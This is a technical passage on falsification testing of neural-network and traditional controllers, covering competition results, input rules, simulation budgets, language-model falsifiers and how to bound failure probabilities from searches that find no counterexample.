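The falsifiers did slightly worse on the networks than on the traditional controllers in one system and better in the other three, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that networks are harder to search in general. But the table leaves out any network whose violations all four falsifiers missed, because it counts as unbroken. The argument that the falsifiers are weak therefore depends entirely on the 12 unbroken networks, and nobody has shown that any of them has a violation.

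Song and colleagues also point out that each falsifier missed violations that another one found, which shows that relying on one falsifier is risky. They say this proves the no free lunch theorem, but an experiment can't prove that theorem, which states that no search algorithm beats any other when the results are averaged over all possible problems. The risk also applies to traditional controllers. Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES missed the violations of the traditional fuel controller in every run, and CMA-ES also missed those of the traditional turbine controller in every run.

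### How convincing are the zeros?

The four falsifiers together ran 36,000 simulations on each of the 12 unbroken networks without finding a violation. That result is more persuasive for some networks than for others, depending on what else we know about the system.

The zeros on the condenser, the water tank and the reactor are the most convincing. The networks' largest errors on these systems were small in the random simulations, and on the condenser and the tank they avoided the overshoot that made the PID controllers fail. The falsifiers also found violations by the traditional controllers in nearly every run, so they could find violations on these plants, at least when they were easy to find.

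None of the four falsifiers found a counterexample for the DDPG lane-keeping network. This probably reflects a real difference between the controllers, because all four falsifiers worked well on the other four controllers, three of which were also networks.

The zero result for fuel control is much weaker evidence, because each of the four falsifiers failed in all 30 runs on at least one fuel controller for which another found a counterexample. All four could therefore miss counterexamples in a new controller too.

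More data from the same runs could narrow this down. According to the *Replication Package*, the result files contain the robustness value, time and simulation count for each of the 30 runs, but the published results omit the robustness values. For the reactor, where the error must stay at or below 0.5, the robustness value can't exceed 0.5. If the lowest value in every run were about 0.4, the largest error found in each run would be about 0.1. If the lowest values were scattered between 0.01 and 0.4, many searches had clearly got stuck, and a better one might find a violation.

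Testers can also check whether a falsifier can search a particular network by giving it a problem with a known answer. Suppose a lane-keeping network drifts 0.4 metres on one known input. The tester can lower the limit from 0.85 to 0.35 metres, which guarantees that a counterexample exists, and run the falsifiers again without giving them that input. If they find a violation in most runs, weak search becomes a less likely explanation for their finding none at the original limit. It remains possible, because violations of the original limit may be rarer or in a different part of the input space.

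### Have later comparisons agreed?

In *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) compared four learned controllers with a traditional one on four systems: a plant that is hard to control because it first responds in the wrong direction, two masses joined by a spring, an underwater vehicle and a small quadrotor drone. Three of their training algorithms (DDPG, TD3 and PPO) also appear in Song and colleagues' study. The fourth, TD-MPC2, combines learning with planning.

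The results are mixed here too. The traditional controller remained competitive in accuracy, simplicity and reliability under several test conditions, while the networks had advantages with nonlinear behaviour, limits on the commands and uncertain operating conditions. In one test, where the commands hit their limits and the plant behaved in ways that the model left out, only the traditional controller became unstable.

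Agyei and colleagues' comparison is fairer than Song and colleagues' in one respect, since all the controllers had the same goal. The traditional design was linear quadratic integral control (LQI), which calculates commands that minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. Agyei and colleagues used the same sum to define the networks' reward. In Song and colleagues' study, each network had its own reward function and each traditional controller kept its original settings.

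But LQI is a weak baseline when commands hit their limits, because its calculation ignores those limits. Agyei and colleagues acknowledge that model predictive control, which can account for them, is arguably a stronger baseline for such problems, but they left it out to keep the comparison simpler. They also used the same LQI weights on every system instead of tuning them. The networks' advantage in the instability test might therefore be smaller against a well-tuned predictive controller, the kind that five of the nine systems in the earlier study had.

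They measured properties such as settling time, overshoot and control effort under test conditions chosen in advance, without using a falsifier. Their results support the view that neither kind of controller is always better, but can't confirm which controllers are harder to falsify.

The claim that testing tools fall short on AI has been repeated without new evidence. A project description on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study cyber-physical systems, states that many state-of-the-art techniques fall short on systems with AI, especially compared with their effectiveness on traditional ones. It gives this as a reason to develop new ways of finding counterexamples but doesn't test it. *CRII*, a project poster by Gaaloul (2025), compares the block types and signal flow of AI-driven and traditional models. Differences in these could help explain why a search gets stuck on a network,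 but they can't show whether the network has a violation that the search missed.

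## How much do the results depend on the search algorithm, the budget and the permitted inputs?

In Song and colleagues' fuel-control tests, changing the tool alone reversed the ranking of two controllers. Keeping the controller fixed and changing only the test can show how much of a result comes from the test. The 2026 competition allows this comparison because several tools searched the same trained network under two different input rules.

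The network holds a magnet in mid-air. Its input is a target position, which may change during a 40-second simulation, and it has to move the magnet to each new target and keep it there. Khandait and colleagues use three requirements for it:

- NN: whenever the magnet's error exceeds 0.005 plus 3% of the target, the magnet must return to within that limit in two seconds and then stay there for one second. This applies from 1 to 37 seconds.
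- NNβ: the same, but with 4% instead of 3%. It is easier to meet, so it is harder to falsify.
- NNx: the magnet must rise above 3.2 during the first second, then settle near 2 and stay between 1.825 and 2.175 from 2 to 3 seconds. Failing any part of this is a violation.

The target may lie anywhere from 1 to 3 for NN and NNβ, but only from 1.95 to 2.05 for NNx.

### The same network under two input rules

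The competition's free rule lets each team choose the shape of the target signal, as long as any jumps are at least three seconds apart. The fixed rule requires a signal with exactly three constant segments.

Uniform random sampling falsified NN in all ten runs under both rules, but it needed an average of 38.6 simulations under the free rule and 277.2 under the fixed rule. So about one random input in 39 violated the requirement under the free rule, and about one in 277 under the fixed rule. On NNx, random sampling did better under the fixed rule, finding a counterexample in eight of ten runs, compared with none of ten under the free rule.

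This may be because the NN requirement concerns how fast the magnet settles after the target changes, so each jump in the target is another chance to fail. A 40-second signal with jumps three seconds apart has room for up to 12 jumps, while a signal with three segments has only two.

NNx depends only on the first three seconds. If the three segments are equally long, the first lasts about 13 seconds, so a single target value decides the outcome. Random sampling found eight violations in about 6,660 simulations, which suggests that roughly 0.12% of the permitted values cause a violation, an interval about 0.00012 wide. Under the free rule, the target can also change during those three seconds, so a violation may require a particular combination of several values. Random sampling found no violations in 15,000 such inputs.

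The free rule permits every signal that the fixed rule permits, so each counterexample found under the fixed rule is also a counterexample under the free rule. Widening the set of permitted inputs can't remove a violation, but it can make one much harder to find. These results therefore don't show whether the network is safer under one rule. A tester who saw only the free-rule result for NNx would have had no sign of a violation that random sampling usually found under the fixed rule.

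One competing team ran its two tools, CRLFal and FlexiFal, only on fixed-format inputs and copied the results into the table for the free rule. The counterexamples are valid under that rule, but the comparison with other tools is misleading. On the requirement that the gearbox stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds, CRLFal has ten successes and a mean of 40.7 simulations in both tables. Random sampling has one success, after 923 simulations, in the free-rule table, so CRLFal looks much better there. In the fixed-rule table, random sampling has ten successes and a mean of 20.5 simulations, about half of CRLFal's.

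Even tools from the same toolbox may not have searched the same inputs under the free rule. Part-X and ConBO-LS both belong to Ψ-TaLiRo, which describes a signal by evenly spaced points and joins them with a smooth curve. On NN, Part-X needed 15.2 simulations on average and ConBO-LS needed 366.9. ConBO-LS samples 100 inputs before it uses any guidance. If about one input in 15 caused a violation, those 100 samples would fail to find one in only about 1 of every 900 runs, yet at least half of the ConBO-LS runs took more than 100 simulations.

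The search algorithms alone can't easily explain such a gap. ConBO-LS combines all the requirements for a model, so it may have kept to the narrow range of targets that NNx permits. To compare two controllers, testers have to use the same range of input values, the same number of points, the same spacing and the same rule for filling in the rest of the input.

### Changing the search algorithm

The fixed rule required every team to use the same signal format, which allows a cleaner comparison of algorithms. Each entry below gives the number of successful runs out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations over those runs.

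| Tool | NN, free rule | NN, fixed rule | NNβ, free rule | NNβ, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) | 0 | 4 (357.8) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 10 (129.2) | 0 | 1 (305.0) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 10 (52.9) | – | – |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 10 (126.6) | 9 (326.1) | 5 (808.8) |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 0 |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (158.2) | – | 10 (170.1) |

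The teams reported these successes themselves. The checker confirmed those of ForeSee, ConBO-LS and GLLMPro, but the tables give no validated count for the other three.

On NN with the fixed rule, all six tools succeeded every time, so the success rate doesn't distinguish them. Their simulation counts differ by a factor of five, and random sampling was the slowest. With the free rule, random sampling had a lower mean than any other tool in this table that succeeded in all ten runs. Its lead over ForeSee is small enough to be chance, since the medians were 27 and 32, but its lead over ATheNA and ConBO-LS is much larger.

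On NNβ with the fixed rule, the success rate for the same network ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the search algorithm. GLLMPro found a violation in all ten runs, random sampling in four and ConBO-LS in none. The difference between random sampling and ConBO-LS is weak evidence that random sampling works better (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09), and ConBO-LS also had to share its 1,500 simulations among the network's requirements. The evidence for a real difference between GLLMPro and random sampling is stronger (p ≈ 0.01).

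The tools' ranking also depends on the exact limit. ConBO-LS was the second fastest on NN but failed completely on NNβ. GLLMPro was slower than every other guided tool on NN, but its mean barely rose when the limit went from 3% to 4%. It may have searched towards large violations that break both limits, such as those after a big jump in the target. Its developers could check this because the language model's output includes the earlier test that each proposal builds on and a short reason for the proposal.

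Guided search can also do worse than random sampling. On NNx with the fixed rule, random sampling succeeded eight times and ForeSee never did (p ≈ 0.0007), while ARIsTEO and ATheNA each reported ten successes. ForeSee was built for requirements that combine several conditions, so its failure here is surprising, and Khandait and colleagues don't explain it. They decline to name a winner of the competition because each tool has its own strengths and weaknesses.

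### Changing the budget

For uniform random sampling, the effect of the budget follows from a short formula. If a random input violates the requirement with probability p, a run of B independent simulations finds nothing with probability (1 − p)ᴮ, so

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ

The table applies this to the magnet controller, with p estimated from the competition's results for random sampling.

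| Budget (simulations) | NN, free rule (p ≈ 2.6%) | NN, fixed rule (p ≈ 0.36%) | NNx, fixed rule (p ≈ 0.12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 4% | 1% |
| 100 | 93% | 30% | 11% |
| 300 | over 99% | 66% | 30% |
| 1,500 | over 99% | over 99% | 84% |

With 1,500 simulations, the success rate on NN is nearly 100% under both rules, so it doesn't show that violations are seven times as common under one as under the other. With ten simulations, most runs find nothing under either rule, and comparing ten or 30 runs might not reveal the difference. A budget of 100 shows it clearly. Similarly, two controllers that failed on 2.6% and 0.36% of inputs would both have success rates near 100% with 1,500 simulations per run, even though the first fails about seven times as often, but the number of simulations needed to find a failure would still distinguish them.

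Solving the formula for B gives the budget needed for a chosen success rate. For a 95% success rate, B is close to 3/p when p is small, which is about 114 simulations for NN under the free rule, 830 for NN under the fixed rule and 2,500 for NNx. The competition's limit of 1,500 is therefore more than enough for NN under either rule but too small for NNx.

The formula does not apply to guided falsifiers, because their chance of success changes as they learn from earlier simulations. A guided search may do no better than random sampling for its first 100 simulations and much better afterwards, or it may get stuck and gain almost nothing from a larger budget. Finding its success rate at another budget requires a survival curve or a new set of runs.

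### Language models as falsifiers

LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, uses a language model to search for counterexamples. In their main tests, the model was OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. They limited each run to 100 simulations because queries to the model cost money. For the permitted inputs, they used the free rule with Ψ-TaLiRo's signal shapes.

LLM-Falsifier found a violation of NNx on the first simulation in all ten runs. It found a violation of NN in one run, after 97 simulations, and never found one of NNβ. These results make NNx look trivial to violate and NN difficult. Random sampling under the free rule gives the opposite order, with no violation of NNx in 15,000 simulations and a violation of NN in all ten runs.

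The low budget of 100 simulations doesn't explain the poor result on NN. Random sampling needed 38.6 simulations on average, so it would succeed in about 93% of runs with the same limit. This estimate is based on only ten runs, and the true rate could be between about 71% and 99%, but even 71% is far above one in ten. Different signal shapes might explain part of the gap, since ConBO-LS also did badly on NN with the shapes from Ψ-TaLiRo.

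GLLMPro's results suggest that the simulation limit matters for language models too. Its median on NN was 113 simulations, so at most five of its ten runs could have succeeded within 100. GLLMPro used a larger model and the fixed input rule, so this is only a rough guide to how LLM-Falsifier would perform with more simulations.

The instant success on NNx looks like a triumph of reasoning, but an experiment by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues points to something simpler. They gave a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, four versions of the prompt:

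1. The first lists the input values by number only and gives the robustness values of past attempts.
2. The second adds the names of the signals and the requirement itself.
3. The third adds samples of the system's output over time.
4. The fourth adds the moment that determined the robustness value, called the critical time, and the output at that moment.

The model falsified NNx on its first simulation with every version, including the first, in which it wasn't told the requirement or what the numbers meant. It probably proposed a value at one end of the permitted range. If the violations lie in a thin strip there, random sampling will almost always miss it, while any falsifier that tries the extremes first will find it at once. Alternatively, the permitted range in this set-up may have differed from the competition's. Replaying the inputs through the competition's checker would settle this.

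On other problems the added information clearly helped. For the gearbox speed limit of 120, the model succeeded in nine of ten runs with the first version of the prompt, with a mean of 25.2 simulations. When the prompt included the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" and the requirement, the model succeeded in all ten, with a mean of 1.4. But the same information made the search worse on one of the five-car requirements, where successes fell from ten to five and the mean rose from 12.0 to 59.0.

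The tool found no counterexample for two of the gearbox requirements, which forbid leaving first or fourth gear too soon after changing into it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the gear signal, which takes only whole values. As a result, the robustness value is the same for many different inputs and cannot guide the search.

The input rule may matter just as much. Under the free rule, random sampling succeeded in one of ten runs on the first of these requirements and three of ten on the other. Under the fixed rule, it succeeded in every run on both, with means of 20.5 and 47.9. Fixed-format signals can jump abruptly, unlike Ψ-TaLiRo's smooth curves, and abrupt throttle changes are a likely way to make a gearbox shift twice in quick succession.

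The choice of language model also affects the results. One five-car requirement is that all four gaps stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. With the full prompt, gpt-5-mini falsified it in all ten runs, using a mean of 9.0 simulations. The smaller gpt-5-nano succeeded once, and the open model gpt-oss-20b never did.

A search that needs fewer simulations can still take longer. On the requirement that limits the car's speed to 35 in the first four seconds while the engine speed stays low, gpt-5-mini needed 3.3 simulations on average and gpt-oss-20b needed 12.0. But each step on the gearbox model took about 82 seconds with gpt-5-mini, which had a high reasoning setting, and 4.4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b. At those rates, the search takes roughly 270 seconds with gpt-5-mini and 53 with gpt-oss-20b. So gpt-oss-20b is faster for this gearbox, but gpt-5-mini would be the better choice for a model that takes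 an hour to simulate.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues rank LLM-Falsifier first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competitors, including two ties. They rank by success rate and use the mean number of simulations only to break ties, which puts a tool with a small budget at a disadvantage. On a nested five-car requirement, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in five runs of up to 100 simulations, with a mean of 58.6. The best 2025 entry, a surrogate-based tool called FReaK, succeeded in all ten runs, with a mean of 176.7.

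LLM-Falsifier therefore ranks third on this requirement. However, the restart formula gives it an average of about 159 simulations per counterexample, slightly fewer than FReaK's 177. Ten runs are too few to establish a difference that small, so it is reasonable to treat the two tools as about equally efficient on this requirement.

### Falsifiers built for neural controllers

The tools described so far work on any controller. Some newer falsifiers are designed for learned controllers, or for the kind of environment they are used in. In Elimelech and colleagues' study, a self-driving car steers from images of the track ahead, using a network trained with SAC. The falsifier can't set those images freely, because they depend on where the car is, so it sets the positions of three obstacles and the simulator computes what the car detects.

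The falsifier stores every obstacle layout it has tried and the full drive that resulted. In most steps, it picks the stored layout in which the car came closest to a collision and moves some of the obstacles. In about one step in five, it draws a random layout and starts from the stored one nearest to it, which keeps the search from staying in one area. A moved obstacle doesn't affect the drive until the car can detect it, so the simulator reuses the drive up to that moment and computes only the rest.

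Elimelech and colleagues compared several versions of this method with uniform random sampling, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation. The genetic algorithm keeps a small population of layouts and creates new ones by combining and changing them. Each method had 20 attempts on a short, a medium and a long track. The table gives the average number of layouts tested before a collision, and then the average number of commands the network computed. The last row shows the version described above.

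| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 84; 3,009 | 182; 11,564 | 240; 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96; 3,457 | 193; 12,586 | 211; 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59; 2,199 | 123; 7,901 | 156; 14,411 |
| Incremental search | 57; 1,766 | 96; 4,703 | 110; 7,518 |

On the long track, the incremental search tested 54% fewer layouts than random sampling and computed 65% fewer commands. Most of the reduction came from choosing better layouts. Reusing earlier drives cut the commands per test by about a quarter, from 91 to 68.

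The evidence is weaker for the short track. The count for random sampling has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so an average of 84 over 20 attempts has a standard error of about 19. If the other methods vary to a similar degree, the gap between 84 and 57 could easily be due to chance. The gap between 240 and 110 on the long track is a little more than twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a real gain. Elimelech and colleagues report no success rates or wall-clock times, so their results cover only one of the three usual metrics.

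The car's network was the same throughout the table. The average number of simulations needed to find a collision fell from 240 to 110 with a better falsifier, and rose from 84 to 240 on a longer track. If someone had presented 84 and 240 as results for an old and a new controller, the new one would have looked almost three times as hard to break. With a budget of 100 layouts, random sampling would have found a collision in about 70% of runs on the short track and 34% on the long one. The longer track spreads the same three obstacles over a larger area, so fewer random layouts place them where they combine to cause a collision.

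If a new falsifier finds failures in an unchanged controller more often or in fewer simulations, the improvement is in the falsifier, and older results for that controller become less reassuring. A claim such as "finding a failure takes 240 simulations" holds only until someone runs a better search. An engineer who changes the falsifier between two versions of a controller therefore has to retest the old version with the new falsifier.

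Elimelech and colleagues also mention recent methods that monitor a network's internal computations and use them to choose the next input. FalsifAI does this by tracking the activity of the network's neurons during a simulation and favouring inputs that produce patterns it hasn't yet covered. A new pattern might lead to new behaviour even where the robustness value doesn't help guide the search. The approach requires access to the network's internals, which a tester may not have for a controller bought from a supplier. Covering more patterns is also not a goal in itself, because the car can still drive perfectly well when a new pattern occurs.

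Synthify instead builds a simple program that imitates the neural controller and uses this proxy in the search. The proxy takes less computation to run than the network, so it should mainly save time. As with ARIsTEO's surrogate model, a simulation with the real network has to confirm any violation found with the proxy. Testers should state whether their simulation count includes runs with the proxy.

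### Correcting for easy and hard problems

A success rate of 100% is impressive only if the problem was difficult. Under the fixed rule in 2026, random sampling falsified nine of the 29 requirements in every run, with a mean of fewer than 50 simulations for each requirement and only 1.5 for one of them. A guided tool's 100% success rate on those nine is therefore no evidence that its guidance works.

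The simplest correction is to divide the number of simulations per counterexample for random sampling by the number for the tool, including failed runs in both. A ratio of 1 means that the guidance didn't help, and a ratio below 1 means that it made the search worse. On NN with the fixed rule, the ratio is 5.2 for ATheNA, 3.7 for ConBO-LS and 1.8 for GLLMPro. On NNβ, it is about 15 for GLLMPro and 1.1 for ForeSee. GLLMPro's means are almost equal, at 158.2 on NN and 170.1 on NNβ, but the NNβ result is much more impressive because that problem was much harder for random sampling.

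If random sampling never finds a counterexample, its results give only a lower limit on how much more efficient another algorithm is. On NNβ with the free rule, random sampling found none in 15,000 simulations, so it probably needs more than 5,000 per counterexample on average. ForeSee needed about 490, so it is probably at least ten times as efficient. This assumes that both searched signals of the same shape, but Khandait and colleagues don't state which shape the random baseline used under the free rule.

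Researchers can also leave out easy problems, as Peltomäki and Porres did when they evaluated OGAN, so that many easy successes don't hide differences on the harder problems. Researchers who do this have to choose the cut-off for easy problems before looking at their own tool's results, or they could drop the problems on which it did badly.

Leaving out easy problems makes sense only for scoring falsifiers. When testers score a controller, a requirement that random inputs violate within ten simulations is the most urgent result in the table. Dividing by the random-search baseline would also be wrong for scoring controllers. If a controller fails on a tenth of all inputs, guided search may be hardly faster than random search, so the ratio would be close to 1 even though the controller fails often.

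For controllers, the random baseline is more useful as a direct estimate of how often permitted inputs cause a violation. Unlike a guided tool's success rate, this estimate doesn't depend on a search algorithm. A larger budget makes it more precise without changing what it measures. It still depends on the permitted inputs, as the sevenfold difference on NN showed.

### What the no free lunch theorem implies

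Researchers sometimes cite the no free lunch theorem to explain why no falsifier performs best on every problem. For example, suppose a controller has four permitted inputs and exactly one of them violates the requirement. If each is equally likely to be the bad one, finding it takes 2.5 simulations on average, whatever the order of testing. Robustness values don't help if, over all possible problems, a low value is as likely to lead away from the violation as towards it. Averaged over all such problems, all search algorithms that never repeat an input perform equally well.

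Real controllers are a tiny and very regular part of that collection. More throttle usually makes a car go faster, and two nearly identical inputs usually produce similar drives. A falsifier that relies on such regularities can beat random sampling on many controllers without contradicting the theorem. So the theorem doesn't justify using random sampling alone or imply that two particular falsifiers will do equally well on a particular network. It also measures work only by the number of inputs tested, so it doesn't cover methods that save work by simulating only part of a drive.

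The theorem implies that a falsifier's advantage must come from assumptions that fit the problem. Bayesian optimisation assumes that similar inputs give similar robustness values, and a language model relies on signals behaving as their names suggest. If a new controller breaks those assumptions, the advantage can disappear or become a disadvantage.

Some tools are also tuned to particular problems. Kundu and colleagues chose the structure of NNFal's neural networks by trial and error, starting small and adding complexity until the success rate on a fixed set of falsification problems was satisfactory. A high rate on that set partly reflects this selection, so it is weak evidence of how well NNFal will do on other problems. Elimelech and colleagues' method had lower averages than all three baselines on every track, but they do not claim it will always perform best because, in their experience,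 different falsifiers work better in different scenarios.

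## What does finding no counterexample say about the chance of failure?

One of the competition's models is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. The steam flow may vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds. In the 2026 results of Khandait and colleagues, ARIsTEO, FalCAuN, ForeSee, ConBO-LS, Part-X and uniform random sampling found no violation in any run under the free input rule. LLM-Falsifier, the language-model tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, also found none in ten runs, though each run had only 100 simulations.

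The controller does violate the requirement. In the 2025 results of Khandait and colleagues, the tool FReaK found a counterexample in all ten runs, and the checker confirmed each one. FReaK needed a mean of 45.1 simulations and a median of 29. The model didn't change between the two years, but FReaK didn't enter in 2026, so the latest table shows only failed searches. Someone who read only that table could easily conclude that the controller is safe.

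### How FReaK searches

Like ARIsTEO, FReaK searches a surrogate model and checks the result on the real simulator. The steps are:

1. FReaK simulates a random input and records the whole trace.
2. It fits a surrogate in which each step is a linear function of the one before. Few real plants are linear, so FReaK describes the state with up to 20 calculated quantities, chosen so that a linear rule fits better. This is called a Koopman model.
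3. It calculates the reachable set, which covers the states that the surrogate can get to with permitted inputs.
4. It writes the requirement as linear constraints, some of them with whole-number variables. A standard solver then finds the trajectory in the reachable set with the lowest robustness value.
5. It runs that trajectory's input on the real simulator. If the trace meets the requirement, FReaK adds it to the data, fits the surrogate again and repeats the search.

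Many falsifiers use only one number from each simulation, the robustness value, while FReaK uses the entire trace. Its solver also chooses all parts of the input signal together. This may have helped on the condenser, where a violation probably needs several swings in the steam flow at the right moments. ATheNA's handwritten score for this model favours large swings from 29.5 seconds onwards, which fits that explanation. If a violation needed six input values, each in a particular tenth of the range, a random input would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing it.

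Extreme input values alone don't seem to be enough. FalCAuN's inputs could only be 3.99, 4.00 or 4.01, and it found no counterexample. FReaK succeeded only under the free rule. Neither year's table contains a success by any tool under the fixed format, with 20 constant segments.

The competition took the condenser from *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018), by Yaghoubi and Fainekos. They found a local search that follows gradients very useful for detecting counterexamples when combined with random sampling or a global optimiser. A gradient shows how a small change at each moment of the input would affect the outcome, so it guides the search much more than the robustness value alone. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey, criticises a gray-box study of this kind for leaving rival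 methods out of its comparison. But the condenser's later history suggests that extra information about the model helps.

In Song and colleagues' study, four falsifiers found no violation in three neural controllers for a condenser. These falsifiers used only robustness values, and on the competition's condenser several tools of that kind missed a violation that FReaK found in every run. This slightly weakens one of the study's more reassuring results, although the competition used a different network and the three controllers' small errors in random simulations still count in their favour.

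### Three quantities that a zero could describe

"The falsifier found nothing" can sound like a statement about how often the controller fails. There are three different quantities involved:

- **The falsifier's success rate** is the chance that one run of a particular tool finds a counterexample within its budget.
- **The violating fraction** is the share of permitted inputs that violate the requirement, with every permitted input equally likely.
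- **The failure probability in use** is the chance that a real drive, or a real hour of operation, violates the requirement.

On the condenser, FReaK has a high success rate and the other methods apparently have low ones, although the controller is the same. The fraction of inputs that cause a violation must be small, because random sampling never found one. The probability of failure in use is unknown, since it depends on how the steam flow varies in a real power station.

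The violating fraction and the failure probability can differ greatly. Suppose gentle braking by the car ahead makes up 20% of the permitted manoeuvres and 95% of real ones, while emergency braking makes up 50% of the permitted manoeuvres and 0.01% of real ones. One controller fails only on gentle manoeuvres, in 0.5% of them, and another fails only on emergency manoeuvres, in 0.2% of them. Both have a violating fraction of 0.1%. But if real manoeuvres within each group resemble the permitted ones, the first controller fails in about one real drive in 210 and the second in one in 5 million.

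To calculate the failure probability in use, testers need a distribution of real inputs, for example from traffic recordings. They also need to define a trial, such as one drive. A failure probability of one in 100,000 per drive means about ten failures a day in a fleet that makes a million drives a day.

### What random sampling can show

Independent random samples give a direct upper limit on the fraction of inputs that violate the requirement, regardless of the controller's internal structure. The earlier formula for runs that all fail to find a counterexample also applies to single random inputs. If the controller meets the requirement on all N inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on that fraction is about 3/N for large N.

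In 2026, ten runs of random sampling on the condenser, each with 1,500 simulations, found no violation. For these 15,000 simulations, the upper limit on the chance of failure is 3/15,000, or 0.0002, so with 95% confidence, at most about one permitted input in 5,000 violates the requirement.

This is compatible with FReaK's ten successes, because FReaK can quickly find violations that random sampling would rarely hit. The limit assumes that all 15,000 inputs were independent. If the ten random runs had accidentally used the same random numbers, there would be only 1,500 different inputs, and the limit would be ten times as high. The limit also applies only to the signal shapes that the random runs used.

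A limit of 0.0002 is weak evidence for a system that people use constantly. If real inputs resembled the random ones, it would allow up to 200 failures in every million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million simulations without a violation. One computer would need 38 days to run them for the learned lane-keeping controller described earlier, at 1.1 seconds per simulation, and most of a year for the traditional controller, at 8.4 seconds.

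When random sampling does find violations, testers can estimate the fraction by dividing the number of violations by the number of simulations, including those in failed runs. The magnet requirement NNβ, with the 4% limit, is a good example. Under the fixed rule, random sampling succeeded in four runs out of ten, after 357.8 simulations on average, and used its full budget of 1,500 in the other six. So:

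- Simulations in successful runs: 4 × 357.8 = 1,431
- Simulations in failed runs: 6 × 1,500 = 9,000
- Estimated violating fraction: 4 / 10,431, or about 0.0004

The published mean of 357.8 leaves out the 9,000 simulations that found nothing, so reading it as one violation per 358 inputs, a fraction of 0.0028, gives an estimate about seven times too high. If the fraction were 0.0028, about 98% of runs would succeed within 1,500 simulations. At a fraction of 0.0004, about 44% would, which is close to the four out of ten that did.

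With only four violations, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.001, and more runs would narrow it. The estimate applies only to inputs drawn uniformly in the fixed format. For example, a real device that moved between the same two positions all day might fail every time or never.

### Why a guided search gives no such limit

The calculation works for random sampling because every simulation has the same chance of finding a violation. A guided falsifier instead simulates more inputs in regions where earlier robustness values were low, so the share of its simulations that find violations is a poor estimate of the share of all permitted inputs that cause them.

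Treating a search's simulations as random samples can make the estimated violating fraction too high or too low. On NNβ, GLLMPro found ten counterexamples in 1,701 simulations. If those simulations were random, the violating fraction would be 0.006, about 15 times the estimate from random sampling. On NNx, the magnet requirement with a narrow range of targets, ForeSee found no counterexample in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. If those inputs were random, the upper limit on the fraction would be 0.0002, but the random-sampling results described earlier put the fraction at about 0.0012, six times that limit.

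Running a guided falsifier for longer doesn't help if the search is stuck. Some guided tools start with a random batch of inputs, such as the 100 that ConBO-LS samples first, and testers can estimate the chance of failure from that batch if they report its results separately.

A guided search that finds no counterexample can still be evidence that no violation exists. Suppose that half of the controllers in some group have a violation, and that the falsifier finds one in 80% of those cases. If it finds nothing in a new controller from that group, the chance that a violation exists falls from 50% to about 17%. But the 17% isn't an estimate of how often the controller would fail if it has a violation. Testers also have to measure the 80% on controllers that they know by some other means to have violations, because otherwise the figure would leave out violations that the falsifier always misses.

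When several tools find no counterexample, their results don't count as independent evidence. If the robustness value gives no useful guidance on a model, all the tools that rely on it may fail for that reason.

### Part-X and its intervals

Part-X tries to combine a guided search with an estimate of the violating fraction. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe it as a family of algorithms with probabilistic guarantees. In outline, with the competition's settings, it works as follows:

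1. Part-X simulates 20 inputs from the whole permitted space. It fits a Gaussian process to the results, which is a statistical model that predicts the robustness value of an untried input and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
2. It uses the model to classify the region. If the predictions are confidently positive throughout, the region counts as satisfying the requirement, and if they are confidently negative, it counts as violating it. Otherwise the region stays unclassified.
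3. It cuts each unclassified region in two, runs more simulations in the parts and fits a separate model to each.
4. It also keeps some simulations for regions it has already classified, so that new results can correct a wrong label.
5. After at most 2,000 simulations, it estimates how much of the space has a negative robustness value and reports lower and upper 95% limits for that share.

Because Part-X divides the inputs into regions, it can concentrate on the boundary between satisfying and violating inputs, where a few more simulations can change the estimate most. Its limits can also be much tighter than those from random sampling. For the condenser with the fixed format, Part-X reports an upper limit of 0.000027. Random sampling would need about 111,000 simulations without a violation to reach that limit.

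The extra precision comes from the statistical model, which assumes that nearby inputs have related robustness values. If that assumption is wrong, the limits can be wrong too. The competition's results provide a way to test the limits, because random sampling gives an independent estimate for the same requirements.

One of these requires the gearbox to stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after changing into it. With the fixed format, Part-X found a counterexample in all ten runs, after 66.5 simulations on average, and the checker confirmed all ten. Yet Part-X's upper limit for the violating fraction is zero. Random sampling also found a counterexample in every run, after 74.1 simulations on average. Ten violations in 741 simulations imply a violating fraction of about 1.3%.

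The table gives limits as small as 0.000027, so the zero isn't a small number rounded down. The 1.3% is calculated from the published mean. Khandait and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they say they chose not to analyse Part-X's intervals in depth.

The same arithmetic gives the estimates below, all for the fixed format. The middle column includes an approximate 95% interval.

| Requirement | Violations found by random sampling | Estimated violating fraction | Part-X interval |
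|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in second gear for 2.5 s | 10 in 741 | 1.3% (0.6–2.5%) | 0–0% |
| Five cars: all four gaps above 7.5 | 6 in 8,380 | 0.07% (0.03–0.16%) | 0–0% |
| Speed below 35 for 4 s at low engine speed | 10 in 1,566 | 0.6% (0.3–1.2%) | 5.8–19.4% |
| Five cars: last gap at most 40 | 10 in 164 | 6% (3–11%) | 28–89% |
| Stay in fourth gear for 2.5 s | 10 in 479 | 2.1% (1.0–3.8%) | 0–7.7% |
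| Magnet, 3% limit | 10 in 2,772 | 0.36% (0.17–0.66%) | 0–13.6% |

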